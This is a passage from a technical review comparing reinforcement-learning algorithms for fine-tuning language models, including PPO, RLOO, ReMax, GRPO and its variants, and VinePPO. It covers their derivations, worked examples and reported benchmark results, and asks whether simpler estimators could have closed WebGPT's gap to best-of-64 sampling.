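Poor tuning may partly explain PPO's weak results for a single answer. Huang and colleagues trained on a million summaries in batches of 512, making four updates per batch, or about 7,800 in total. WebGPT's largest run had 2,304 updates at a much lower learning rate, on a harder task, so its policy might have improved with more training. But Nakano and colleagues chose to stop there because of the KL budget, which longer training with the same settings would have exceeded. To do better within that budget, PPO needed to improve more per nat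 of KL, which a different learning rate or a more accurate value function might have achieved.

A single PPO answer would have needed more than twice its actual gain, on the log-odds scale used earlier, to match best-of-64. A coding error peculiar to OpenAI is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Menick and colleagues at DeepMind used a different algorithm and still found that one answer from the RL policy fell far short of the best of 64 from the supervised model.

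Tuning is a weaker explanation for why PPO added so little once both models generated 64 answers. The team tuned PPO by the reward-model score of its individual answers. A more thorough search by the same measure could have found a policy with better but even less varied individual answers, leaving best-of-64 with less to choose from. To improve the best-of-64 result, the team would have had to generate 64 answers from each candidate policy and choose the settings by the quality of the selected answers.

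## Is REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline enough?

Researchers can tune PPO's sensitive settings better or use an algorithm without them. REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) has no value function, clipping or $\lambda$. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO's extra components solve problems that rarely arise in RLHF, and reported that RLOO trained better models than PPO.

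### A baseline from the other answers

REINFORCE works best when its baseline is close to the policy's average reward on the prompt. RLOO estimates that average by sampling $k$ answers to the prompt and comparing each one with the mean of the others:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of answer $y_i$ after the KL penalty.

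Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used this estimator to train a network that plans short routes through 20 cities, a small version of the travelling salesman problem. Four samples for the same problem already provide a baseline, so the method needs no extra network. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020), they traced the idea to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende. They found the estimator simple and strong, but knew of no recent work that had included it as a comparison.

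The estimate is unbiased because the answers are independent draws. For two different answers $i$ and $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_j\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[R_j]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The last factor is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting the other answers' rewards therefore leaves the average update unchanged.

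The KL penalty makes the reward depend on the policy's parameters. RLOO omits the gradient term that this dependence adds, but its estimate stays unbiased because the term is $-\beta$ times the average gradient of the log-probability, which is zero.

A closely related method subtracts the mean of all $k$ rewards, $\bar R$, including the answer's own. The mean of the others is $(k\bar R - R_i)/(k-1)$, so

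$$R_i - \frac{k\bar R - R_i}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\big(R_i-\bar R\big).$$

RLOO weights each answer by its reward minus the mean of all $k$ rewards, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$. Using that mean as the baseline, without the multiplier, shrinks every update to half its size with two answers and three-quarters with four, but doesn't change its direction. A higher learning rate can compensate.

Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post. Their mean reward is 0.6.

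| Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO weight | Deviation from the full mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.27 | −0.2 |
| −0.3 | 0.90 | −1.20 | −0.9 |

Training makes the top two summaries more likely and the bottom two less likely. Adding 10 to all four rewards would leave the weights unchanged, so a constant offset in the reward model's scores for this prompt has no effect. If all four summaries had the same reward, every weight would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

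A few answers per prompt are enough for a good baseline. If the size of each answer's gradient is unrelated to its reward, $k$ answers with the leave-one-out baseline estimate the gradient as precisely as $k-1$ answers with the prompt's true average reward as the baseline. With $k=4$, knowing that average would save only one answer. PPO's value function could in principle save more, because it makes a separate prediction for every token.

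Kool and colleagues tested the leave-one-out baseline on a generative model with $10^{20}$ possible hidden codes. With four samples, the logarithm of the gradient's variance was 13.8 without a baseline and 7.1 with the leave-one-out baseline. If those are natural logarithms, the variance fell more than 800-fold. The estimator was already well established outside language modelling by 2022. That year, *Gradient Estimation with Discrete Stein Operators*, by Shi, Zhou and colleagues, described it as a powerful variant of REINFORCE and built a more elaborate estimator on it.

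### Why RLHF might not need a value function

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO came from control tasks, where networks started from random weights and a few noisy updates could ruin a policy. RLHF starts with a trained language model that already strongly favors some tokens over others. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on dialogue, they found that after the first token, a single token had about 60% of the probability at each step, and the top 16 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, had more than 90%. They concluded that gradients in RLHF are much less noisy than the vocabulary size suggests. They think earlier reports that REINFORCE failed on text came from weak starting models.

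These token probabilities are only indirect evidence about gradient noise, and the training results are a better test of it. Even if the top token has a probability of 60% at every step, the chance of choosing it 50 times in a row is about one in 100 billion, so the policy can still produce a huge variety of answers. The noise depends on how much the rewards for those answers differ and how large a gradient each one contributes.

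PPO treats each token as an action and each unfinished answer as a state. But the reward model scores only the finished answer, and the only rewards before that are the KL penalties. The effect of adding a token is also completely predictable, because the new state is just the old text plus that token. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole answer as one action in response to the prompt. A problem with a single action and an immediate reward is called a bandit problem.

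Like PPO, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline makes an answer more likely by adjusting each token's probability, but it gives every token in the answer the same weight.

Equal weights are unbiased but can be noisy. Suppose a summary of the beach post opens well and then, by chance, says that the couple will drive to the beach. If the summary scores below average, REINFORCE makes the good opening less likely along with the error. A good value function would have predicted a high score after the opening, so the penalty would have fallen on the later error. This noise remains even when transitions are predictable, because the policy's own choices are random.

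Whether a value function is worthwhile depends on how accurate it is. With $\lambda$ below 1, PPO relies partly on the value function's predictions. This practice, called bootstrapping, reduces noise but adds some bias. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that RLHF has too little noise to justify the bias.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *ReMax*. They pointed to three features of RLHF that PPO doesn't exploit: generating an answer is fast compared with many simulations, transitions are predictable, and the reward applies to the whole answer. Their algorithm generates two answers to each prompt, one sampled in the usual way and one made by always choosing the most likely token. The sampled answer's weight is its reward minus the other answer's reward. If the most-likely-token answer scores 1.0, a sampled answer that scores 1.4 gets a weight of 0.4, and one that scores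 −0.3 gets −1.3.

This baseline is also unbiased, because the most-likely-token answer doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples. However, the policy learns only from the sampled answer, whereas in RLOO it learns from every answer it generates. An earlier version of the paper, *ReMax* (2023), gives the main code in six lines, compared with more than 30 for PPO. ReMax doesn't need four of PPO's hyperparameters: the clipping range, $\lambda$, the value function's learning rate and the number of passes through each batch.

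### Removing PPO's parts one at a time

To test the argument about bias, Ahmadian and colleagues trained the Llama model on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, the setting without bias, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

Next the researchers removed the clipping. Training was no worse, and may have been slightly better. They also removed the probability ratio that clipping acts on. With $\lambda=1$, no clipping and no ratio, PPO becomes what they called vanilla policy gradient, which is REINFORCE with a learned baseline for each token.

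Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in all the team's runs. They took only two gradient steps on each batch, and the policy hadn't yet changed at the first, so clipping could only take effect at the second. Clipping was also rare in WebGPT. The result is good evidence that clipping is unnecessary when a policy changes slowly between batches. It doesn't show what would happen with larger updates or heavier reuse of the same answers.

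The $\lambda$ test is also limited because it measured reward on one model and one dataset. The best setting depends on how accurate the value function is, and a poor one makes a low $\lambda$ look worse than it would with a better one. PPO users can also apply the result by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

### How much better were the trained models?

The main experiments used two human preference datasets, OpenAI's Reddit summaries (93,000 comparisons) and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (112,000). Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset and the Llama model on the dialogues. For each combination of model and dataset, every method that needed a reward model used the same one.

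GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with reference answers for 1,000 test prompts. The references were human-written summaries for the Reddit posts and the human-preferred replies for the dialogues. Each model generated one answer per prompt, choosing the most likely token at every step. For each method, the team used the checkpoint with the highest reward on the test prompts.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer. REINFORCE here uses a moving average of past rewards as its baseline. RAFT is a form of best-of-n fine-tuning, and DPO learns directly from the preference pairs. $k$ is the number of answers drawn per prompt.

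| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Mean length, dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 tokens |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% | 52.8 tokens |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 tokens |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 tokens |
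| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 tokens |

The paper's best-known claim, that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, doesn't quite match its own table. In the table, vanilla policy gradient leads PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points, and REINFORCE with the moving average leads by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3.

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about 2 points if the two results are independent. The lead of about 3 points on summaries could be chance, but the leads on dialogue are too large for that. This calculation leaves out differences between training runs, which add more uncertainty.

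Vanilla policy gradient still trains a value function, so its lead over PPO comes from dropping the bootstrapping, the clipping and the ratio. Removing the clipping and the ratio had made little difference, so the bootstrapping ($\lambda<1$) likely caused most of the 20-point gap on Llama. If so, PPO with $\lambda=1$ would have closed most of that gap. Replacing the learned baseline with a simple moving average raised the win rates each time, but by no more than 3 points, so the value function was evidently contributing very little, even as a baseline.

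RLOO with four answers beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, and beat REINFORCE with the moving average by between 5.8 and 8.8. Its baseline is probably one reason. Suppose answers to one prompt score around 3, answers to another score around −1, and the moving average is 1. REINFORCE then encourages every answer to the first prompt and discourages every answer to the second. These effects cancel over many samples, but until then they add noise. RLOO avoids this by comparing each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. RLOO may also have learned from more data. If each method saw the same number of prompts per step, RLOO with $k=4$ trained on four times as many answers as PPO.

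More answers per prompt didn't always help RLOO. On dialogue with Pythia, it did 3.9 points better with two than with four, though that difference is less than two standard errors and may well be noise.

### RLOO against best-of-n fine-tuning

RLOO and RAFT can use the same answers, which makes them easier to compare. At equal $k$, RLOO had the higher win rate in all six comparisons. Its average win rate across the three settings was 61.3% with two answers and 61.9% with four, compared with 56.1% and 59.5% for RAFT. RLOO with two answers did slightly better on average than RAFT with four.

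RAFT learns less from each group because it trains only on the highest-scoring sample. In the beach example, it would train on the summary that scored 1.4 and ignore the other three, including the one that scored −0.3. It also trains on the top sample just as strongly when the whole group is bad. If four summaries scored −2.0, −2.1, −2.2 and −2.3, RAFT would still train on the first at full strength, while RLOO would give it a weight of only 0.2.

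RLOO was also less sensitive than RAFT to noisy rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues added random errors with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5 to the reward model's scores. Both methods' rewards fell, but RAFT's fell far more when the standard deviation was 3 or 5.

Random error that has nothing to do with the answer averages out of RLOO's update, for the same reason that a baseline does. It slows training but doesn't change the direction of the average update. RAFT, however, selects the highest-scoring answer, and noise can make it select the wrong one. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the better of two answers is on average 0.56 above the mean. If the scores also contain errors with a standard deviation of 3, the true reward of the higher-scoring answer is on average only 0.18 above the mean.

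A strong KL penalty caused a similar problem for RAFT. With a coefficient of 0.1 on the Pythia dialogue task, RAFT and RLOO ended equally far from the starting model, and RLOO had the higher reward. With coefficients of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT gained less reward than RLOO and also moved further from the starting model. The researchers suggested that a large penalty can change which answer ranks first, which affects RAFT more because it trains only on that answer.

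PPO clearly beat best-of-n fine-tuning under human feedback in AlpacaFarm, but in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments RAFT beat PPO in all three settings, even with only two answers per prompt. This disagreement means the quality of the PPO runs needs a closer look.

### Was PPO a strong opponent?

PPO lost by the most on the Llama dialogue task, where its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words. They also read less naturally, with a perplexity of 40.4, compared with 27.6 for RLOO with four sampled answers per prompt. A policy that answers requests for help this briefly has probably not trained well. The comparison is therefore better evidence that PPO can fail under ordinary settings than that a well-trained PPO policy would lose by 32 points.

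On Reddit summarisation, Ahmadian and colleagues' best RLOO policy beat the human-written summaries 77.9% of the time, while their PPO policy did so 67.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues used the same data and a Pythia model of the same size, and their best PPO policy won nearly 80% of the time. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because Huang and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-3.5, but a more carefully built PPO system may well have matched RLOO on this task.

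Two differences in training could explain why Huang and colleagues' PPO did better:

- Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO and used the lower one. Huang and colleagues used $3\times10^{-6}$, which lies between them.
- Ahmadian and colleagues trained for 600 steps with 512 answers per batch, or at most about 307,000 summaries for PPO. Huang and colleagues used a million.

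Comparing algorithms after a fixed number of steps favours those that learn quickly. Learning quickly is an advantage when training is expensive, but the comparison doesn't show which algorithm would eventually produce the better model.

Answer length may also have affected the win rates. On the Llama dialogue task, methods that wrote longer answers won more often, from PPO at 16.5 tokens up to RLOO with $k=4$ at 60.6. The win rate then levels off, with DPO writing by far the longest answers, at 104 tokens, and winning slightly less often than RLOO. GPT-4 may have preferred longer answers, or the very short ones may have been unhelpful. Win rates alone can't separate these explanations, and no humans judged the answers.

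This objection applies less to the summarisation results, because GPT-4 was told to look for precise and concise summaries without unimportant details, whereas for dialogues it was told only to judge which reply was more helpful. PPO's deficit was also much smaller on summaries than on the Llama dialogues.

The reward curves come from the reward model, so they aren't affected by GPT-4's biases, including its bias towards longer answers. RLOO and REINFORCE reached higher rewards than PPO in all three settings, so they were better optimisers in these runs. That doesn't guarantee better answers, because a stronger optimiser can also exploit a reward model's mistakes faster, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't study over-optimisation.

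### What other teams found

In the best independent comparison, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with both PPO and RLOO, using the same reward model and prompts. RLOO sampled four answers per prompt. A GPT-4 model judged the results on three helpfulness benchmarks.

| Model | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | MT Bench | Mean length |
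|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 | 1,729 characters |
| PPO | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 | 1,843 characters |
| RLOO | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 | 2,200 characters |

RLOO's answers were 19% longer than PPO's, but its lead of 13.8 points on the length-adjusted benchmark suggests that length explains only part of the difference. In one example, the extra text was useful. Asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", the RLOO model spelled out the word and correctly counted three, while the PPO model just answered two.

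Wang and colleagues put some effort into making PPO work. They initialized the value function from the reward model and ran two rounds of training, starting the second from the best checkpoint of the first. Even so, PPO's gain on Arena Hard was smaller than the margin of error. RLOO gained 29 points with the same reward model, so the reward model wasn't the obstacle.

RLOO also reached a much higher reward during training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the value function had made PPO biased and unstable, but they didn't test this by changing one part at a time, so poor settings could also explain the result.

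Nvidia used RLOO again in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which cites the earlier comparison as the reason for choosing it over PPO and DPO, so it adds no new evidence about PPO. But it does show how much the reward model matters. Starting from a model that scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, RLOO reached 69.8, 80.7 or 87.0 with three different reward models. The 17-point gap between the best and worst of these is about two-thirds of the 26-point gap between RLOO and PPO in the earlier study.

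Several other groups have reported simpler methods that do as well as PPO. *REBEL* (Gao, 2024) replaces the policy gradient with a regression that predicts the difference in reward between two answers, and reports results similar to or better than PPO's with less computation. (This is a different Gao from the one who led the over-optimisation study.) Anyone can now test RLOO, since Ahmadian and colleagues worked with Hugging Face to add it to TRL, a widely used open-source training library.

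*REINFORCE++* (Hu, 2024) adds several of PPO's techniques back to REINFORCE to make it more stable, but still leaves out the value function. The dispute over PPO is therefore partly about which of its parts to keep. For example, a team can use clipping with RLOO's baseline.

A convincing defence of PPO would compare it with RLOO after tuning both equally well, and these studies don't include that comparison. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) examines PPO carefully but compares it with DPO, which doesn't train on fresh answers from the policy, so a better result for PPO wouldn't show that it needs its value function.

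The evidence supports using RLOO for RLHF on single answers. RLOO is simpler than PPO, uses less memory, and matched or beat PPO wherever researchers compared them directly. The evidence that RLOO would outperform a well-tuned PPO is much weaker.

### Could RLOO have rescued WebGPT?

These experiments compared training algorithms with one another, and none compared RLOO with best-of-n sampling from the starting model. They therefore can't by themselves explain why a trained policy lost to the best of 64 answers.

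They do give a sense of how large an improvement a different algorithm might bring. On Reddit summaries, RLOO with four answers won 77.9% of its comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 67.6%. In log-odds, the difference is

$$\ln\frac{0.779}{0.221}-\ln\frac{0.676}{0.324}\approx 1.26-0.74=0.52.$$

WebGPT's PPO policy trailed best-of-64 by about 0.43 on the same scale, so the improvement from plain REINFORCE, about 0.15, would have closed about a third of the gap. But this assumes that a result on short summaries judged by GPT-4 would carry over to browsing sessions judged by people, and the PPO run in the summary comparison may have been weak.

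There are good reasons to doubt that REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline would have been enough for WebGPT. Ahmadian and colleagues' main complaint about PPO was bias from the value function, and WebGPT's settings already limited that bias. Nakano and colleagues didn't discount later rewards, set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and counted a whole completion as one step. If an answer took four completions, the temporal-difference error at the last one kept a weight of $0.95^3$, or 86%, in the advantage of the first. For writing answers, WebGPT was already close to the setting that did best in the $\lambda$ test.

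In browsing, by contrast, most of the credit for a search made 50 steps before the end did depend on the value function, so replacing it could have removed a serious bias. But the case for treating a whole session as one action is also much weaker, because a session contains dozens of separate decisions and the policy can't predict what a search will return. RLOO would still be unbiased, but it would give the same weight to every search, click and quotation in a session. It would also need several complete sessions for each question.

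RLOO would have suited one part of WebGPT well. After each session, the policy wrote 15 extra answers from the same references, for a total of 16. For each answer, the average of the other 15 rewards would have been an excellent baseline, without a value function or extra sampling.

GopherCite was trained with A2C, which has no clipping, but a single answer from its policy still fell well short of best-of-64. Removing PPO's clipping would therefore not have been enough. Menick and colleagues used a value function, so a better baseline might have helped, but they didn't test one.

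RLOO also doesn't obviously fix the other early disappointment, that reinforcement learning added little once both models drew many answers. Like PPO, it maximises the average reward of a single answer, which doesn't reward variety. Petrenko and colleagues found that RLOO reduced entropy less than GRPO did, but still considerably. Ahmadian and colleagues measured how varied the wording was, but their scores fall as answers get longer, so we can't tell from them how much best-of-64 would gain from an RLOO policy.

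## When do a value function and clipping still help?

The evidence for RLOO comes mostly from experiments on short summaries and single chat replies. Researchers have since tried similar estimators on mathematical reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens and on agents that take dozens of actions. Simple estimators still beat ordinary PPO on most of these tasks, but methods that evaluate individual steps accurately have often done better than both.

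### What GRPO keeps from PPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped ratio and replaces the value function with a group average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for the change. A value function is usually about as large as the policy, and training it to be accurate at every token is hard when only the last token receives a score.

For each prompt, GRPO draws $k$ answers and converts their rewards into advantages:

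$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}.$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets the same advantage, and the policy maximises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio.

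GRPO's mean includes the answer's own reward, while RLOO's doesn't. As the previous section showed, this only shrinks every weight by the same factor, which a higher learning rate can undo. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which matters more because the divisor changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

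| Correct answers | Correct answer, mean subtracted | Wrong answer, mean subtracted | Correct answer, GRPO | Wrong answer, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The division doubles the weights in the evenly split group and triples them in the lopsided one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions count for more than they should if the goal is average accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) goes further and says the formula gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided. The single wrong answer in the second row does get the largest weight, but its group gets less total weight than the evenly split one. Ignoring signs, the eight weights add up to 5.3 in the lopsided group and 8.0 in the evenly split group.

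With many answers per question, the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. Dividing by it amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. Going from 0% to 10% on a question, or from 90% to 100%, then counts about three times as much as going from 50% to 60%. A team might want the extra weight on questions the policy almost never solves, so the bias isn't necessarily harmful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates GRPO to two of its variants through this same standard deviation.

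*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) raises a different objection. Only groups with both right and wrong answers give a signal, and in those groups the mean misstates the policy's success rate. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, mixed groups of eight average about 15% correct. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but doesn't remove it. However, the error doesn't bias RLOO's average update, because groups that are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to it.

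GRPO's other bias comes from dividing by answer length. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets only −0.001. The policy can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes both divisions. The result is RLOO's estimator with PPO's clipping, apart from the constant factor.

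In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. GRPO kept answers from growing without limit and made wrong answers much shorter, while preserving accuracy. All five open-source PPO implementations that the researchers checked had the same length bias, so removing the value function isn't what causes it.

Dropping the divisions seems to matter less for accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed one part of GRPO at a time on a 1-billion-parameter model learning grade-school mathematics. After 80 steps, Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, and standard GRPO scored 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average was about 1 point higher, which is less than the 1.5-point difference between its two seeds.

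### How well does a value function judge a step?

GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO give every token in an answer the same weight. A value function could improve on this because it can be used to identify which step of a solution determined the result, but only if its predictions are accurate.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested the accuracy of PPO's value function on mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model completed each of its own partial solutions 256 times. The share of correct completions gave a close estimate of the partial solution's true value, which the paper compared with the value function's prediction.

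The value function often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa. Its predictions were also less accurate later in a solution. In a second test, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value function scored the best one highest. For most of training, it did so little more often than the 20% expected by chance.

This value function had looked well trained by the usual measure, because it explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes. A value function can score high on that measure even if it can't compare steps at all. If the policy solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a value function that only distinguishes the easy questions from the hard ones explains 64% of the variance.

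VinePPO replaces the value function with extra samples. At each step of a solution, it has the policy write nine continuations and uses their average reward as the value. If three of nine continuations succeed from before a step and six of nine from after it, the step's estimated advantage is $6/9-3/9=0.33$. This estimate is unbiased but very noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 here.

The extra samples made each training iteration up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times as fast on the larger model and 3.0 times as fast on the smaller. Its final accuracy, measured with one answer per problem, was also higher than that of PPO, GRPO and RLOO for both models and both sets of problems.

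Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned PPO thoroughly, searching over its KL penalty, batch size, number of passes, sampling temperature and $\lambda$, and then used the same settings for VinePPO. For GRPO and RLOO, they searched only over the KL penalty. All methods trained on 64 answers per question, but VinePPO also generated extra continuations, so RLOO might have narrowed the gap if it had used the same amount of computation to generate more answers.

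The best $\lambda$ for PPO was 1, as in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. At that setting, a bad value function can't bias the update, because it serves only as a baseline. PPO therefore fell behind mainly because its value function removed too little noise. These results suggest that PPO's usual value function contributes little, but that accurate values for individual steps can be worth computing. This is narrower than Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion that RLHF doesn't need a value function.

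### Repairing PPO on long reasoning

Poor value functions do more damage when $\lambda$ is below 1 and answers are long. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with PPO's usual settings. The model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell as soon as training started. The team traced the failure to two problems with the value function.

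First, teams often initialise the value function from the reward model, which learns to score only finished answers and tends to give incomplete ones low scores. The value function's predictions therefore rise as an answer gets longer, whatever the answer contains. If they rise by 0.01 per token and $\lambda=0.95$, this bias alone gives a token far from the end an advantage of about 0.20, and a token five steps from the end about 0.05. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern in their runs and blamed it for the shrinking answers.

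That explanation is incomplete, since an error that was the same for every possible next token would cancel on average, as a baseline does. Initialising the value function from the reward model also doesn't always make answers collapse. Stiennon and colleagues did this too, and their summaries grew longer. Yuan and colleagues provide better evidence that the value function's starting point matters. Answers stopped collapsing when they froze the policy, had it generate answers, and trained the value function on the results before starting PPO.

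The second problem was that little of the final reward reached the early tokens of a long answer. With $\lambda=0.95$, a token 100 steps before the end receives only 0.6% of it, so the value function learns mostly from its own predictions. The team trained the value function with $\lambda=1$, so that its target was the actual outcome, and kept $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy's advantages. They called the resulting algorithm value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

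The table gives results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with answers limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Correct with one answer | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| PPO with a pretrained value function | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| VC-PPO (both repairs) | 41.9% | 76.6% |

VC-PPO needed both repairs to overtake GRPO. With a 16,000-token limit, it scored 48.8% on the 2024 exam and GRPO scored 38.9%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the lead is about three problems, and it shrinks to one with 32 attempts (73.3% against 70.0%). GRPO scored slightly higher on a test of science questions.

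*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, added several more changes and scored 60.4% on AIME 2024. With the same base model, ordinary PPO had scored about 5%, and DAPO, the GRPO variant with a higher upper clipping limit, had scored about 50%.

Among other changes, VAPO adapts $\lambda$ to the answer's length $l$, using $\lambda = 1-1/(\alpha l)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a 400-token answer gets $\lambda=0.95$ and a 4,000-token answer gets 0.995. The advantage then depends mainly on the next 20 tokens in the short answer and the next 200 in the long one, a twentieth of the answer in each case.

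VAPO also adds a supervised loss on correct answers, which makes rare successes count for more, so its lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the benefit of a value function. Still, VC-PPO and VAPO both show that on long reasoning, PPO can beat methods that use group averages once its value function is good enough.

A simpler way to keep PPO from failing is to set $\lambda=1$ throughout, as Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reasoning project, did in 2025. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports an average of 45.9% on five mathematics benchmarks for the project's 7-billion-parameter model, and 51.4% for a model of the same size trained with Dr. GRPO. The two projects used different base models and training questions, so we can't use these scores to rank the algorithms, but they do show that PPO can learn long reasoning without a specially pretrained value function.

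With the value function already repaired, Yuan and colleagues got scores of 41.3% at $\lambda=0.95$, 41.9% at 0.99 and only 29.4% at 1. This fits the usual trade-off between bias and noise, because an accurate value function makes a slightly lower $\lambda$ worthwhile. They chose lower values partly to speed up learning, so a longer run at $\lambda=1$ might have reached similar scores.

### Checked answers and learned reward models

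Most of these experiments rewarded the policy only when a program verified that its final answer was correct. Unlike the learned reward models in WebGPT and GopherCite, such a program stays equally accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point. It can still reward a correct number reached by faulty reasoning, but over-optimisation is a much smaller problem.

Yuan and colleagues therefore set the KL penalty to zero, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops it for the same reason. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory that the frozen starting model would need. GRPO doesn't require checked answers. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and 64 sampled answers per question. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 46.8% to 51.7%, measured with one answer per problem before and after.

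When the reward is reliable, a better optimiser nearly always gives a better policy, but with a learned reward model it may only reach the point of over-optimisation sooner. So the gains from VC-PPO and VAPO are good evidence about PPO as an optimiser, but only weak evidence about what people would have thought of WebGPT's answers.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO at the same KL divergence from the starting model. This finding applies better to WebGPT, and it supports the idea that a more accurate value function could have improved WebGPT's performance within the same KL budget.

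The type of reward also affects how well a group baseline works. When all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, a reward that only checks correctness gives no signal, but a reward model's graded scores can still favour the least bad answer. Group baselines may therefore waste fewer samples in RLHF than in mathematics.

### Clipping when samples are out of date

Clipping has no effect with only one policy update per batch, because every probability ratio starts at 1. *DeepSeekMath* used this setup, so GRPO's clipping had no effect in the paper that introduced it.

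Suppose other updates have raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.25 before training reaches the sample that contains it. The probability ratio is 2.5, so without clipping, the token's gradient would be weighted 2.5 times as heavily as in a fresh sample. Clipping removes that gradient if the advantage is positive and leaves it unchanged if the advantage is negative.

Small changes in token probability also compound over a long answer. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the whole answer has become $1.01^{500}\approx 145$ times more likely. Correcting exactly for the fact that an older policy generated the answer would multiply its weight by 145, and a few such answers could dominate a batch. PPO avoids this by treating each token's ratio separately, which makes the correction only approximate. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), another recent variant, takes the geometric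 average of the ratios, here 1.01, and clips the whole answer at once. Its upper limit is 1.0004, so this answer would contribute no gradient if its advantage were positive.

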